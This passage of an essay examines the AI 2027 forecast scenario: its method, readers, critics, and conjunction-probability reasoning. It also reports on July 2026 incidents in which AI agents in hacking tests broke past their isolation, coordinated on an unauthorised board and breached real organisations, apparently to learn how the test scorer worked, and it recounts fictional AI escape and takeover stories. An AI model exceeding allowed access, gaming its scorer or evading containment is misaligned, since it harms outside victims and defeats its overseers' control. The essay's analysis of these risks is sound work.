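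The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 readers. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo gives an example of what the exercises added. A player suggested asking the AIs to design a working lie detector. Two hostile governments could then test each other's leaders every day and trust a treaty, but a president could also test his own staff for loyalty. In that game he did, which led to a coup and a countercoup. None of the team had thought of this before.

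So the method can turn up consequences that a list of trends would miss, but Lifland also describes how the story made the forecast harder to change. In AXRP's *50* (2026), he says that when they began writing, 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought equally likely to prove too early or too late. By publication his median had moved later, but shifting the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they mostly left it. This wasn't dishonest, because the whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, but a spreadsheet would have been much easier to correct. The separate timing forecasts on the website mainly set out the team's reasoning after much of the plot was in place, though they look like the story's foundation. The forecasts of computing power and of the AIs' goals did come first.

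Lifland also points out a problem that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't cover. If there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary, an author who always picks the most likely event will write a story in which nothing extraordinary ever happens, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. So a realistic scenario has to include some improbable events, and any particular one will look far-fetched. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more.

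The happy ending of AI 2027 was the hardest part to write. The team wanted one in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but couldn't find political assumptions for it that seemed realistic, so the slowdown lasts only a few months and depends on luck. Their difficulty was similar to the imagination gap that Vicsek and Pinter found among students in Budapest, although the team, who are professional forecasters, would say that good outcomes really are less likely. They also held a contest for other people's scenarios, which drew about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were poor.

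### Readers and critics

The scenario quickly found readers. Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, on 15 April, within two weeks of its release. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended it while noting that "nobody has a crystal ball". Manuel's Effective Altruism Forum post, also titled *AI 2027*, suggested sharing the scenario with sceptics and people new to the subject. Lifland says the team hoped for this, because a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.

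Its most powerful known reader is Vice President J. D. Vance. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read it and that he worried about such things. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance wondered what would happen if America paused and China didn't. In the race ending, that is roughly the reasoning that gets everyone killed. The scenario clearly reached him, but he either came away with a different lesson or kept the view he already had, and nobody has traced a government decision to his reading it. (He is also a character. The team has him winning the presidential election of 2028, though Kokotajlo says that they were guessing.)

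Kokotajlo takes this kind of reading seriously. He told Sun that he worries about AI companies quoting the scenario to investors, or using the Chinese rival in it to justify cutting corners on safety, but he argues that they would find another excuse without it. He worries much less that a model might read *AI 2027* and learn to take over. He compares such a model to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery, and says that you should remove the raccoons but still shouldn't get on the rocket.

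Many critics, several of whom Sun summarises, attacked the form of AI 2027 as well as its predictions. Some said that the story hides how much people can still change, and that its authors' credentials make doom look inevitable. Another complained that forecasts mix evidence with advocacy. The LessWrong user titotal found errors in the model behind the dates and argued that the scenario gave a dangerous illusion of certainty. Others simply called it science fiction.

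Kokotajlo replies that most fiction is "dangerous to learn from" because its writers want to entertain or prove a point rather than describe reality correctly. The difference is real, since his team was trying to predict 2027 and a novelist loses nothing by getting it wrong. But the team also wanted people to finish reading the scenario. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had criticised Chiang's essay, says in *Introducing AI 2027* that he volunteered part-time from October 2024. He rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and the others say on their website that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland thinks the rewriting probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

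*AI 2027* isn't a myth by Kermode's definition, at least for its authors, who say on the first page that they are depicting one of many possible futures. When Kokotajlo announced it, he wrote only that he hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". Some readers still took it as a statement of what would happen, which was always likely with a year in the title. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were later.

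Because AI 2027 gives dates, people can check its predictions. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The AI Futures Project was grading its own scenario, but anyone can repeat most of the comparison.

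The grade also covers only the easier predictions, those for 2025 and 2026, which the team made mainly by extending existing trends. They say the later years are much less certain. A good score on the growth of computing power is little evidence about whether AIs will secretly pursue goals their makers don't share. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), is a limited credential for the same reason. In it he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but neither prediction was about a machine with its own aims.

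Yudkowsky has now told a takeover story himself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares first argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They then tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from a company called Galvanic and eventually releases a virus that gives people cancer. They don't claim that events will go this way, and compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can't predict its moves but can predict that you will lose.

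This is more consistent with the 2007 essay than *AI 2027* is, because the argument comes first and would still hold if every detail about Sable were wrong. But Yudkowsky also warned in that essay that remembered fictions "rush in and do your thinking for you", and a reader may well remember Sable long after forgetting the argument. Kokotajlo and his colleagues took a different risk by putting dates and numbers into their plot, which events can prove wrong, whereas almost nothing that happens in the next few years could show that the story of Sable was a bad one.

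### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, although it can't raise the story's probability. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes experiments that show this. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, even though every future with both events is also one with a break. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the scenario easier to picture.

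The same error can cost money. In a 1993 study, business students about to travel to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for insurance against terrorism on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance that covered the entire trip, including that flight.

If a takeover story has seven steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all seven happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, even though each step is likely. *AI 2027* has far more than seven steps, and many are much less likely than 90%. Lifland puts the chance of AIs developing the particular goals they have in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%. Kokotajlo accordingly calls the probability of literally this scenario "extremely small".

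That doesn't make a takeover unlikely. If there were seven independent ways for people to lose control of AI, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 52%. Yudkowsky reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a chain of likely events will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. A reader of *AI 2027* might therefore be too sure of the disaster it describes and not worried enough about the others.

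Sceptics can misuse the arithmetic as well. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe an argument that AI is dangerous only if every condition on a long list holds. This is a good objection to a single scenario, but a poor one to the risk in general unless every route to catastrophe needs all the conditions. Nearly every route probably does share some conditions. Most takeovers require AI that is much more capable than today's and has goals that conflict with ours, so the routes aren't independent and my 52% would be too high. The disagreement is mainly about those shared conditions, and a story can't settle it.

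### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Heffernan also says that fear of rogue machines draws attention away from present harms, such as biased data, surveillance and the energy that AI consumes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits.

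Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. The samples were large enough to detect a big distraction effect.

However, Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said shortly after reading headlines. Parliamentary committees have a limited number of meetings and newspapers have a limited number of pages, so discussion of extinction could crowd out discussion of surveillance without changing anyone's opinion of surveillance. The experiments also didn't test Heffernan's claim about displacement, which concerns what people in the industry can't admit to themselves and seems hard to test by experiment.

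In *Strong and weak AI narratives* (2025), Paolo Bory, Simone Natale and Christian Katzenbach are more concerned with what public debate is about. They call stories about future machines that match or surpass people "strong" and accounts of how existing systems work and what they do "weak", referring to the kind of AI and not to how persuasive the story is. They want weak narratives at the centre of the debate. Their position is compatible with the experiments, because people can stay worried about existing systems even if they seldom hear them discussed in depth.

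*AI 2027* doesn't fit neatly into either kind of narrative. It opens with unreliable assistants that order a burrito and check before paying, and with junior programmers who can't find work. By the end, AIs are deciding whether humanity survives. Bory and colleagues recognise that the two kinds of narrative interact, and here the ordinary opening makes the ending more believable. The ending could also draw attention to the more ordinary concerns, because readers who came for the apocalypse first have to read several pages about jobs and computer security.

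### The break-ins of July 2026

When Heffernan wrote in 2023, she could fairly say that no machine had done anything much like what the risk writers feared. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, however, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

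OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also from August, says the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One of the models published a malicious code package that ran on 15 systems.

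These events weaken the claim that the fear rests only on fiction, because there are victims, records and an outside investigation. A critic can dispute what the records mean, but can no longer say that AI agents act outside their limits only in stories. Showing that the agents learned this behavior from science fiction in their training text wouldn't help the critic, since they would still have broken into Hugging Face's systems.

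The agents were in a test that asked them to hack, and they carried on past its boundaries. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. That isn't rebellion, and it resembles the Wells Fargo branch staff and their sales targets more than Skynet. It does fit the technical argument, in which a system pursues the score instead of what the score was meant to measure. But that argument also requires goals that last beyond the task and a determination to resist correction, and this case establishes neither. OpenAI took a week to find out about the agents but was then able to contain them.

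In the January 2027 entry of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model could, if it escaped, hack into servers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection. The team doesn't know whether the model would want to. Real agents broke into an outside company in July 2026, six months before that date, so *AI 2027* did not exaggerate how soon AI would be capable of serious unauthorised hacking. But the July incidents don't show that any model can survive for months on stolen computers while people hunt for it, which is harder than breaking into a company.

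Heffernan could also point out that people set up every one of these tests. OpenAI built the environment that failed to hold its agents, and Anthropic misconfigured its own. A headline like "AI attacks company" leaves those people out, an omission Hermann calls sociotechnical blindness. The complaint is fair, and it gives regulators somebody to hold responsible. It is less reassuring about the machines, because the takeover in "AI 2027" also begins with a company that trusts its safeguards too much.
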